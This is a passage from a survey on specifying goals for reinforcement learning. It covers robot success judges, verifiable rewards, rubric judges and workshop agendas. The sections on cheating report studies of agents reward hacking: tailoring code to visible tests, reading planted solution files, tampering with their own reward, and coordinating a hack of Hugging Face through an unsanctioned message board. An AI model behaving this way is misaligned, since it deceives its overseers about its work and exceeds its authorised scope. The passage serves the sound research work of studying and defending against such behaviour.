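Reward programs read facts such as `has_coffee` from a simulator, but a robot in a real office has to infer them from camera images. One solution is to train a classifier on pictures of the finished job and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. The agent may then find scenes that the classifier wrongly accepts because they are unlike any in its training data.

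In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues proposed variational inverse control with events (VICE), which keeps retraining the classifier as the agent learns. The user's pictures are the examples of success, and the situations the agent has recently reached are the examples of failure. If the robot finds that the classifier accepts an empty brown mug as a success, pictures of that mug soon appear among the failures, and the classifier learns to reject them. Real successes also end up among the failures, but they match the user's pictures, so the classifier gives them around a 50% probability of success instead of rejecting them.

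A user can avoid collecting pictures by describing the goal in words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The reward for a situation s is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings,

r(s) = I(s) · T / (‖I(s)‖ ‖T‖),

where I(s) is the embedding of the camera image and T is the embedding of the sentence. If the embeddings were just (4, 3) and (3, 4), the reward would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real ones have hundreds of numbers.

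In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Juan Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid using only rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. They described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid reliably learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest CLIP model they tried could teach it to kneel. Adding a neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot" can help, because the software can then ignore parts of the image unrelated to the difference between the two sentences.

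A pose is visible in a single picture, but much of the coffee task isn't. Suppose the robot were rewarded when the picture from a camera pointed at the desk matched the sentence "a cup of coffee on the desk". If a colleague had left a cup there, the robot would earn full reward before it moved. An empty cup may look the same as a full one, and the plants are outside the picture. Even with a wider view, adding "and no trampled plants" might not help, since *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that vision-language models handle negation badly and reward behaviour that the instruction excludes.

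### How often the judges are wrong

Newer systems show a whole video to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The team's own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points.

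To train it, the team needed examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain only successes. They therefore reversed hindsight replay, turning successes into failures. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when they paired it with the instruction to clean the pot, and a partial success when they cut it short.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) suggests that such training may not carry over to other data. The researchers collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. RoboReward 8B reached 62%, below the 68% of the general model it was built from, and the four other specialised detectors also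 did no better than the models they were built from. One of them had a previously reported ordinary accuracy of 81% on a dataset in which 80% of the attempts were failures, but it turned out to answer "failure" almost every time.

The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its place. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning behind the errors of Gemma 4, the best open model, and found that it tended to treat unclear cases as successes. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as inside the bowl. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, as wrong answers came with more of it than right ones. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points.

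More recent models do better, at least on familiar robots. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* that a specialised judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on. GPT-6 Astra, which was given fewer images, reached 93.3% on the same type. On robots and laboratories new to its robot training, the specialised judge scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was built from. It also labelled 93% of public videos correctly, but only after Chen excluded a third of them because a person couldn't clearly tell whether the robot had succeeded.

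### What false successes do to learning

Even a fairly accurate judge hands out mostly undeserved rewards when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. The share of its "success" verdicts that are correct is

(0.77 × 0.05) / (0.77 × 0.05 + 0.23 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15,

so 85% of the rewards go to failures. At an accuracy of 95.2%, about half still do.

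These errors follow patterns. For example, Gemma 4 accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. A robot rewarded by this judge could learn to stop at half a turn every time, like the robot that learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. Random errors would mainly slow learning down, because a success would still earn 0.77 on average and a failure 0.23.

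Missed successes are less dangerous than false ones, since a robot that goes unrewarded once may be rewarded the next time it does the same thing. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* compared the two kinds of error by training agents on simulated rewards that each contained only one kind. False successes lowered the final score more than missed ones did.

Tests on a real robot arm show that the quality of the judge can matter a lot. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the arm on two new tasks with three sources of reward, then gave each trained policy 20 attempts.

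| Source of the reward | Toy monkey placed on a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91 points on the team's benchmark, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward 8B. In simulation, more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Scores from 1 to 5 also worked better in simulation than yes-or-no answers.

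A designer can also make the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model answering yes or no accepted too many failures, so it counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This removed many false successes but risked rejecting some real ones. A threshold can't catch failures that the judge scores above it, and an agent that learns from the judge will keep repeating any such failure that is easier than doing the task.

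## Tests and rubrics as goals for language-model agents

A computer program is easier to judge than a robot on video because software can run it. Developers therefore often state the goal of a coding or mathematics agent as an automatic check. A program must pass a set of tests, a maths answer must match an answer key, or a proof must satisfy a proof checker such as Lean. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifiable rewards and write that these rewards are now the basis of most open reasoning models.

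Automatic checks take few resources to run, and a model can't sway them with flattery or a confident tone, which may win over a person comparing two answers. Training on such checks has also brought large gains. In one study from the review, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from solving 5% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, to 76%. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems trained with reinforcement learning have since resolved famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem.

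Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the check. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. One explanation is that it had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on newer problems.

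### One training step

A popular algorithm for these rewards, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's answers with each other. Suppose the task is to write a short function. The model writes eight versions, and software runs the tests on each. If rᵢ is the reward for version i, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two versions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two that passed score 1.73 and the other six −0.58. The software then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions with positive scores and less likely to write the others.

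If all eight versions pass, or all fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time. A passing version gets the highest score, 2.65, when it is the only one of the eight to pass, so the rarest successes change the model most.

This helps the model learn to solve hard problems, but the formula rewards a rare cheat just as much. If one attempt exploits a flaw in the tests and no honest attempt passes, the cheat scores 2.65 and each honest attempt scores −0.38.

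### What a test suite leaves out

Suppose a coffee pot holds eight cups, and the task is to write a function that returns how many pots to brew for a given number of people. A model might write the function below, and the designer might check it with the three tests that follow.

```python
def pots(people):
    return people // 8

assert pots(8) == 1
assert pots(16) == 2
assert pots(40) == 5
```

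The symbol `//` divides and rounds down. The function passes every test because 8, 16 and 40 are all multiples of eight, but it returns one pot for nine people, so someone goes without. The tests are so underspecified that a list of the three expected answers would also pass, although it couldn't handle any other number.

Training doesn't correct this. Suppose that of the eight versions, two correctly round up, four round down and two crash. The six that pass each score 0.58. Rounding down gets twice as much reinforcement in total as rounding up because the model wrote it twice as often. A fourth test with nine people would catch the mistake. It would also catch the list of answers, unless the model could see the new test and add its answer to the list.

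Published test suites have similar gaps. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 29%. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Language models can write additional tests, but they are poor at judging whether those tests work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether each new test would block a particular wrong fix. Running the tests showed that 30 of its 61 positive verdicts were wrong. Only one of the seven flawed tasks that the model reported as repaired had actually been repaired.

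Proof checkers are stricter, but they too depend on how someone stated the problem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

Answer checkers for mathematics tend to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. A checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

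If such errors are random, they mostly slow learning down, as they do when a model judges videos of a robot. If the check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the average advantage of a right answer is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, J was only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500. Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

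Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers gave full marks to any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When the word earned full marks only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The error rate before training may be a poor predictor of the result, because an exploit that is rare at first can become common. Learned reward models have the same weakness under heavy optimisation.

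Some developers train models without an answer key by rewarding whatever answer the model gives most often. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. With longer training, though, the model can become increasingly confident in its mistakes. In another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

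### Rubrics

Many tasks have no answer key and no tests. A good reply to a medical question, for instance, has to be accurate, complete and safe. Developers can list such requirements in a rubric and have another language model, the judge, mark each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. With a single criterion, such as "the answer matches the key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

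One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A language model wrote the rubric from the reference answer. The table uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to the rubric's labels.

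| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | optional | 0.3 |
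| Avoids ignoring the risk of correcting too fast | pitfall | 0.9 |

Suppose an answer applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 mEq at once. It meets two criteria and earns 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32, despite recommending five times the suggested dose. If the judge also gives credit for the calculation criterion, overlooking that the answer meets only its first half, the reward rises to 0.45.

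Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score out of 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
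| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

In the main experiments, rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, relative to a judge without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers fitted to that model's scoring, though this is a weaker explanation for the gain on the multiple-choice test.

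Later work supports that suspicion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured how many of the criteria newly accepted by the judge were unanimously rejected by three leading models.

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
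|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The most common error was marking a criterion with several parts as met when the answer satisfied only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example.

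A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one. They chose the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

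About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking for errors or unwanted content. A model can meet most criteria of the first kind by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much harder to list every way an answer can go wrong, which was also the problem with the plants and the lava. Their evidence comes from one training run per setting, with only language models as evaluators, and doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

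*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the standard recipe raised rubric scores without a matching gain in independently measured quality. It proposes a reward that changes during training, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how models come to exploit them. Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some rubrics for mathematics penalise faulty reasoning that a correct final answer would hide.

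### How often strong models cheat

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that recent leading models were reward hacking, including OpenAI's o3 on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent replication on one of those tasks. A language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but one with more detail about the situation reduced the number to three in ten.

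The boat-racing agent that circled the lagoon for points had no information showing that its designers wanted it to finish the race. Current agents can read instructions, so researchers can test whether they cheat when the instructions make the intention clear. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories of work. Most tasks made clear that the agent should do the work itself but also contained a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a link to a finished proof. The table gives cheating rates for six of the agents.

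| Agent | Mathematical research | Software engineering | Average of ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 15% | 78% |

The average includes a measure of how far agents shift their estimates to agree with the user, which isn't strictly a cheating rate. The figures also come from tasks designed to tempt the agent to cheat, so they don't show how often it cheats in ordinary use. But they show that a good record in one kind of work is weak evidence of good behavior in another. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs and then opened them in its next step.

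Telling agents not to cheat usually reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured this effect more closely by adding a folder with the solution and tests to each of 89 programming tasks and recording whether agents accessed those files.

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
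| A general warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, since a designer who knew about a flaw could usually fix it. The rates without any instruction are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read them and offered to start again, which seems closer to a misunderstanding than to cheating.

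How often models cheat also depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues gave four of their five models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The same models cheated at most 2% of the time on another reward-hacking benchmark.

A more consistent finding is that difficulty encourages cheating. Agents accessed the planted files more often on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) also found that leading coding models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Honest attempts at such problems rarely earn reward, so a training algorithm that compares attempts has little to reinforce except cheating.

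Cheating can have consequences outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Phan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's account, report that reward gaming contributed to the incident.

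### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate flaws. Some models were given instructions that described the flaws and asked them not to exploit these. Other models had learned about the flaws from about 70,000 artificial documents.

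Most of the models learned to cheat, but the effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. Models that had learned from the documents misbehaved in 6% to 13% of cases on average across the tests. Much of this came from a single test, in which one model framed a colleague 65% of the time. A version of that model trained without the flaws also came to behave somewhat worse, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed when its instructions described the flaws, and never learned to cheat from the documents alone.

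A larger experiment at Anthropic found a stronger effect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to get an answer key and tampered with its own reward. It had never made an unauthorised attack before this training.

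The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to earn reward beyond the current task. It seems to have learned the fairly specific goal of scoring well on whatever task it was doing. This problem is hard to detect because ordinary behavioural tests gave little hint of it.

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because that had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. Similarly, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards earn the same reward as long as the grader is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test which of the two a model is doing. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one programming style and the developer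 another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each style is more common in the copy trained to believe the grader prefers it, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. In two honesty tests, whether a late version kept its promises and whether it falsified records also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

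Developers can limit the spread through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable in this task, so that doing so doesn't teach it to disobey. Anthropic's 2025 study found that this reduced the spread. Qi and colleagues recommend searching the training tasks for flaws and monitoring what models do in them, and using inoculation prompting for the exploits these measures miss.

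### How far better tests help

Designers can prevent many exploits by fixing the graders and tests. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, making the graders for a set of agent tasks harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate successes. Another study found that repairing the 18 worst test suites in a collection removed about half of the reward that wrong programs were likely to receive.

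*Multi-step SWE* (November 2026), a coding benchmark, treats everything the agent writes as potentially hostile. The grader rebuilds the program from its source code, keeps the expected results where the agent can't read them, and gives no reward if any tests fail to run. Some tasks use altered versions of public tests, so an agent can't pass by memorising the published answers. In the coffee example, this would mean checking numbers of people that the model had never seen.

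Such measures can remove the advantage of cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examined coding agents in a strengthened environment where they solved 60% of tasks overall. Attempts that tailored the program to the visible tests made up 30% of the total and succeeded 52% of the time. Agents may resort to this on harder tasks, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut reduced their chances, but the shortcut clearly wasn't an easy way to earn reward.

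The protection may not last as models improve. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. Anthropic reports that its newer models show less of a kind of reasoning linked to its models' cybersecurity incidents, probably because of better training environments. It also reports that its tests before release had failed to reveal how serious the problem was. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

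After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet GPT-6 Astra averaged 47% on CheatBench, which has different tasks and temptations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

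## How workshops and surveys have set the agenda

The first workshop on Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning, held in Stockholm in July 2018, already had reward hacking on its programme. Edwards, Himanshu Sahni and Charles Isbell, all then at Georgia Tech, organised it with Kaushik Subramanian of the company Cogitai and Michael Littman of Brown University. Later workshops on related subjects focused less on problems with rewards and more on what agents can learn without them.

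### Stockholm, 2018

The organisers argued that people who design experiments usually start with a goal and must work backwards to a reward function that will probably lead to it. Non-experts find this especially hard, and agents may hack the resulting reward function. Hand-written rewards can also be brittle, so that a slight change in the environment, such as moving the filing cabinet in the office example, leads to very different and possibly unsafe behaviour. The organisers proposed designing goals instead of rewards, for instance with demonstrations, pictures, speech or text. Their call for papers had four main headings.

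| Heading | Topics included |
|---|---|
| Problems with reward design | reward hacking, adversarial attacks, rewards that don't generalise, explaining learned goals to people |
| Methods of reward design | reward engineering, shaping, intrinsic rewards (which an agent gives itself, for example for seeing something new) |
| Methods of learning rewards | inverse reinforcement learning, interactive learning, supervised learning, evolutionary methods |
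| Methods of goal design | target images, imitation, curricula, task hierarchies, speech, text and sketches |

The target images were close to Ashley Edwards's own research. Her planned thesis was titled "Perceptual Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning" (Georgia Tech, *PhD Proposal by Ashley Edwards*, 2017).

Three of the accepted papers came from CHAI and belong under learning rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has the agent ask the designer questions, and also fits under the first heading because it starts from a reward that may be wrong. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the maximum-entropy method beyond a single task. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with people who plan in large steps, such as "get to the station, then find the platform". According to CHAI's summary (2018), the hierarchy-aware algorithm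 stayed accurate on a toy problem where a standard method failed, and also predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another.

Temporal logic is missing from the call's list of topics, although Littman and Isbell had both worked on Littman and colleagues' 2017 proposal for a logic in which operators expire. The workshop accepted a paper on the subject anyway. Camacho, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, describe a robot that should make sure a patient takes some medicine, but only after lunch. In the notation used earlier, the formula is

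F medicine ∧ (¬medicine U lunch),

and satisfying it earns 100 points. Software turns the formula into a finite-state machine and adds potential-based shaping, which puts the paper under methods of reward design. The shaping helps planning programs that look only a few steps ahead and would otherwise see no reward for serving lunch. It clearly improved their results on problems from a planning competition. In the worst case, though, the machine's size grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula.

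The example also shows that a correct formula can still produce an odd reward. Once the patient has eaten and taken the medicine, the formula stays true, so the robot collects 100 points at every remaining step. Without discounting, that comes to 1,000 points if ten steps remain but only 400 if four remain, which gives the robot a reason to rush the patient's lunch. Camacho and colleagues give a longer formula that awards the points only once.

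### Learning without rewards

By December 2023, goal-conditioned learning had a workshop of its own. The organisers of NeurIPS's *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) wanted only papers about agents that pursue a given goal, and warned that they would reject work on reinforcement learning in general. They saw a practical advantage in letting users specify an outcome with a single observation instead of a mathematical reward function. But they spent more of their call on links to five other areas of research:

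- In self-supervised learning, a model makes its own training examples from unlabelled data, as an agent does when it relabels a failed run with the place it reached.
- Representation learning compresses observations into short lists of numbers that keep what matters for the task.
- Probabilistic inference can estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal.
- Metric learning looks for a useful measure of distance, such as the number of steps between two places. One accepted paper deals with distances that depend on direction, which happens wherever a door opens only one way.
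- Duality means replacing an optimisation problem with a related one that may be easier to solve.

None of these areas has much to say about whether the user has chosen the right goal.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference's *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards* (2024) returned to that problem in one of its four groups of topics, "reward-free task specification", which covered preferences, language, demonstrations, safety and social constraints. The other three concerned large datasets without rewards, the use of foundation models (large models trained on broad data), and exploration without rewards.

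The workshop's 2025 statement of aims explains the appeal. Models of language and images learn general skills from huge amounts of unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning has no equally scalable way to do so. The statement then gives the difficulty of writing reward functions as an additional reason to look for other signals. The organisers reused the statement for the 2026 workshop but changed the subtitle from "Ingredients for Developing Generalist Agents" to "Towards Scalable General-Purpose Agents". Amy Zhang of the University of Texas helped to organise both workshops, as well as the 2023 workshop on goals.

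The accepted papers show a similar emphasis. The 2023 workshop accepted 31, and the 2025 list has 28, not counting a duplicate. The table groups them mostly based on their titles, so a few could reasonably fit in other categories.

| Theme | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, exploring, and learning skills or representations | 22 | 14 |
| Conveying or inferring what people want | 4 | 7 |
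| Reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 |
| Applications and other subjects | 4 | 7 |

The second row includes papers on text, gameplay videos and finite-state machines in 2023, and on preferences, demonstrations and language feedback in 2025. The only paper in the third row is *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. Interpretability, which the Stockholm organisers had named as a particular interest, doesn't appear in any title on either list. Researchers kept studying reward hacking, as the many 2026 studies of coding agents show, but those who studied agents without rewards and those who studied faulty rewards had less reason to attend the same workshop.

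Training an agent without rewards mostly postpones the problem of specifying its goals. An office robot that has explored the building for a month may know how to reach every room, but someone still has to tell it to bring coffee and avoid damaging the plants. The advantage is that mistakes in the specification are easier to fix. With successor features, for example, the designer can raise the penalty for damaging plants without retraining the robot.

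### Feedback from the world

A 2026 ICML workshop, *RLxF* ("RL from World Feedback"), turned to feedback from consequences that instruments can measure. Its organisers credit human feedback with much of the success of language models, but argue that relying on it alone limits how far training can scale, how objective it is, and which tasks it can cover. For example, a meter can measure a computer system's energy use, which people can't judge by looking at the system's output. The organisers' other examples include response times, economic returns, health indicators and safety records. The verifiable rewards that developers use for coding agents fit the same idea.

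Measurements avoid some errors of human judgement, such as mistaking a hand in front of the camera for a successful grasp, but someone still has to decide what to measure. The boat-racing agent also learned from a measured outcome, the game's score, which didn't count finishing the race.

Measurements also have to be weighed against each other. Suppose one way of running a data centre uses 100 units of energy and answers requests in 50 milliseconds, while another uses 80 units and takes 90 milliseconds. The second is better only if saving a millisecond is worth less than half a unit of energy, and measuring energy and response time doesn't tell us whether it is. The ICML organisers recognise part of this problem. Their open questions include how to combine different kinds of feedback with human input, and how to handle feedback that is noisy or arrives late.

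### A programme for logical specifications

Researchers who specify tasks in logic have set out their agenda mostly in tutorials and surveys, including an AAAI tutorial and an overview by Suguman Bansal. In February 2026, Alur, Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan brought the work to a wider audience with *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. They describe the theoretical limits of logical specifications and practical ways to work within them.

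The same four researchers give the technical details in a 2025 tutorial of the same name. They accept that when a task has no time limit, it may be impossible to translate it into rewards or to give guarantees about learning, so they recommend setting a limit of H steps wherever the task allows. Any formula then translates into a reward of 1 at step H if the run has satisfied it, and 0 otherwise.

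In the office, an ordinary discounted reward favoured the 8-step route, where the robot had a 5% chance of stepping on a plant, over the safe 12-step route. If the reward comes only at step 100, both routes are discounted equally, and the safe route has the higher expected reward, 1 versus 0.95 before discounting. But the robot then has no reason to hurry, and it gets no feedback until step 100.

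The tutorial also describes a less familiar difficulty: agents tend to learn whichever first step is easiest. Suppose a warehouse robot must visit either of two corners and then a shelf. It reaches the top corner 80% of the time and gets from there to the shelf 90% of the time. It reaches the bottom corner 99% of the time, but a wall blocks the way from there, so it gets to the shelf only 10% of the time. An agent that receives the same reward for either corner will probably learn to go to the bottom one.

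Their algorithm, DIRL, represents the task as a graph in which each arrow is a subtask, such as "reach the top corner without hitting an obstacle". It trains a policy for each arrow, estimates how often that policy succeeds, and looks for the path whose success rates have the highest product. In this example, the product is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, through the top corner and 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.10, through the bottom one. DIRL has to train the policies in a certain order, because training the robot to leave a corner requires knowing how it will typically arrive there. DIRL did better than earlier methods on a simulated task of picking up and placing objects, using fewer than 400,000 samples. But it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so the theorem about time limits doesn't cover it.

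The tutorial also cites work on verification, which means checking a trained policy mathematically before or while it runs, for example by calculating every state a robot could reach. Verification could catch a policy that tramples plants when the formula forbids it, but it could not detect that someone had left the plants out of the formula.

Whether formulas are more intuitive than rewards is far from settled. The tutorial describes them that way, but Zhao and Campos considered LTL too hard for most users, and the non-experts in the study by Rani and colleagues made more mistakes with goals than with rewards. To keep such questions apart, Abel and Ho suggest that researchers separate the syntax of a goal, or how someone writes it down, from its semantics, or what it means. A language can then score well on one and badly on the other.

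### An argument against fixed specifications

All of this work aims to improve specifications. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a philosophical paper that first appeared in December 2025, argues that no improvement will be enough for the most capable systems as long as the specification stays fixed. The argument covers reward functions, learned reward models and written principles, and is based on three problems.

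David Hume observed that facts about what people do don't establish what they ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he was right, no single score can rank every outcome correctly.

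Spizzirri calls the third the "extended frame problem". A widely used AI system changes the world its designers had in mind, and with it the meaning of the words they used. Suppose developers train an assistant to get people's consent, which they define as explicit approval. Users grow attached to it and start approving things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets consent as its developers defined it, but it is doubtful whether this is the consent they cared about.

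Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. More data about people's choices helps only if the choices reflect consistent values, which Berlin denied. Keeping a separate score for each value avoids a false ranking, but the system still has to choose an action, and the data can't determine which value should take priority. Both remedies also go out of date as the system changes the world.

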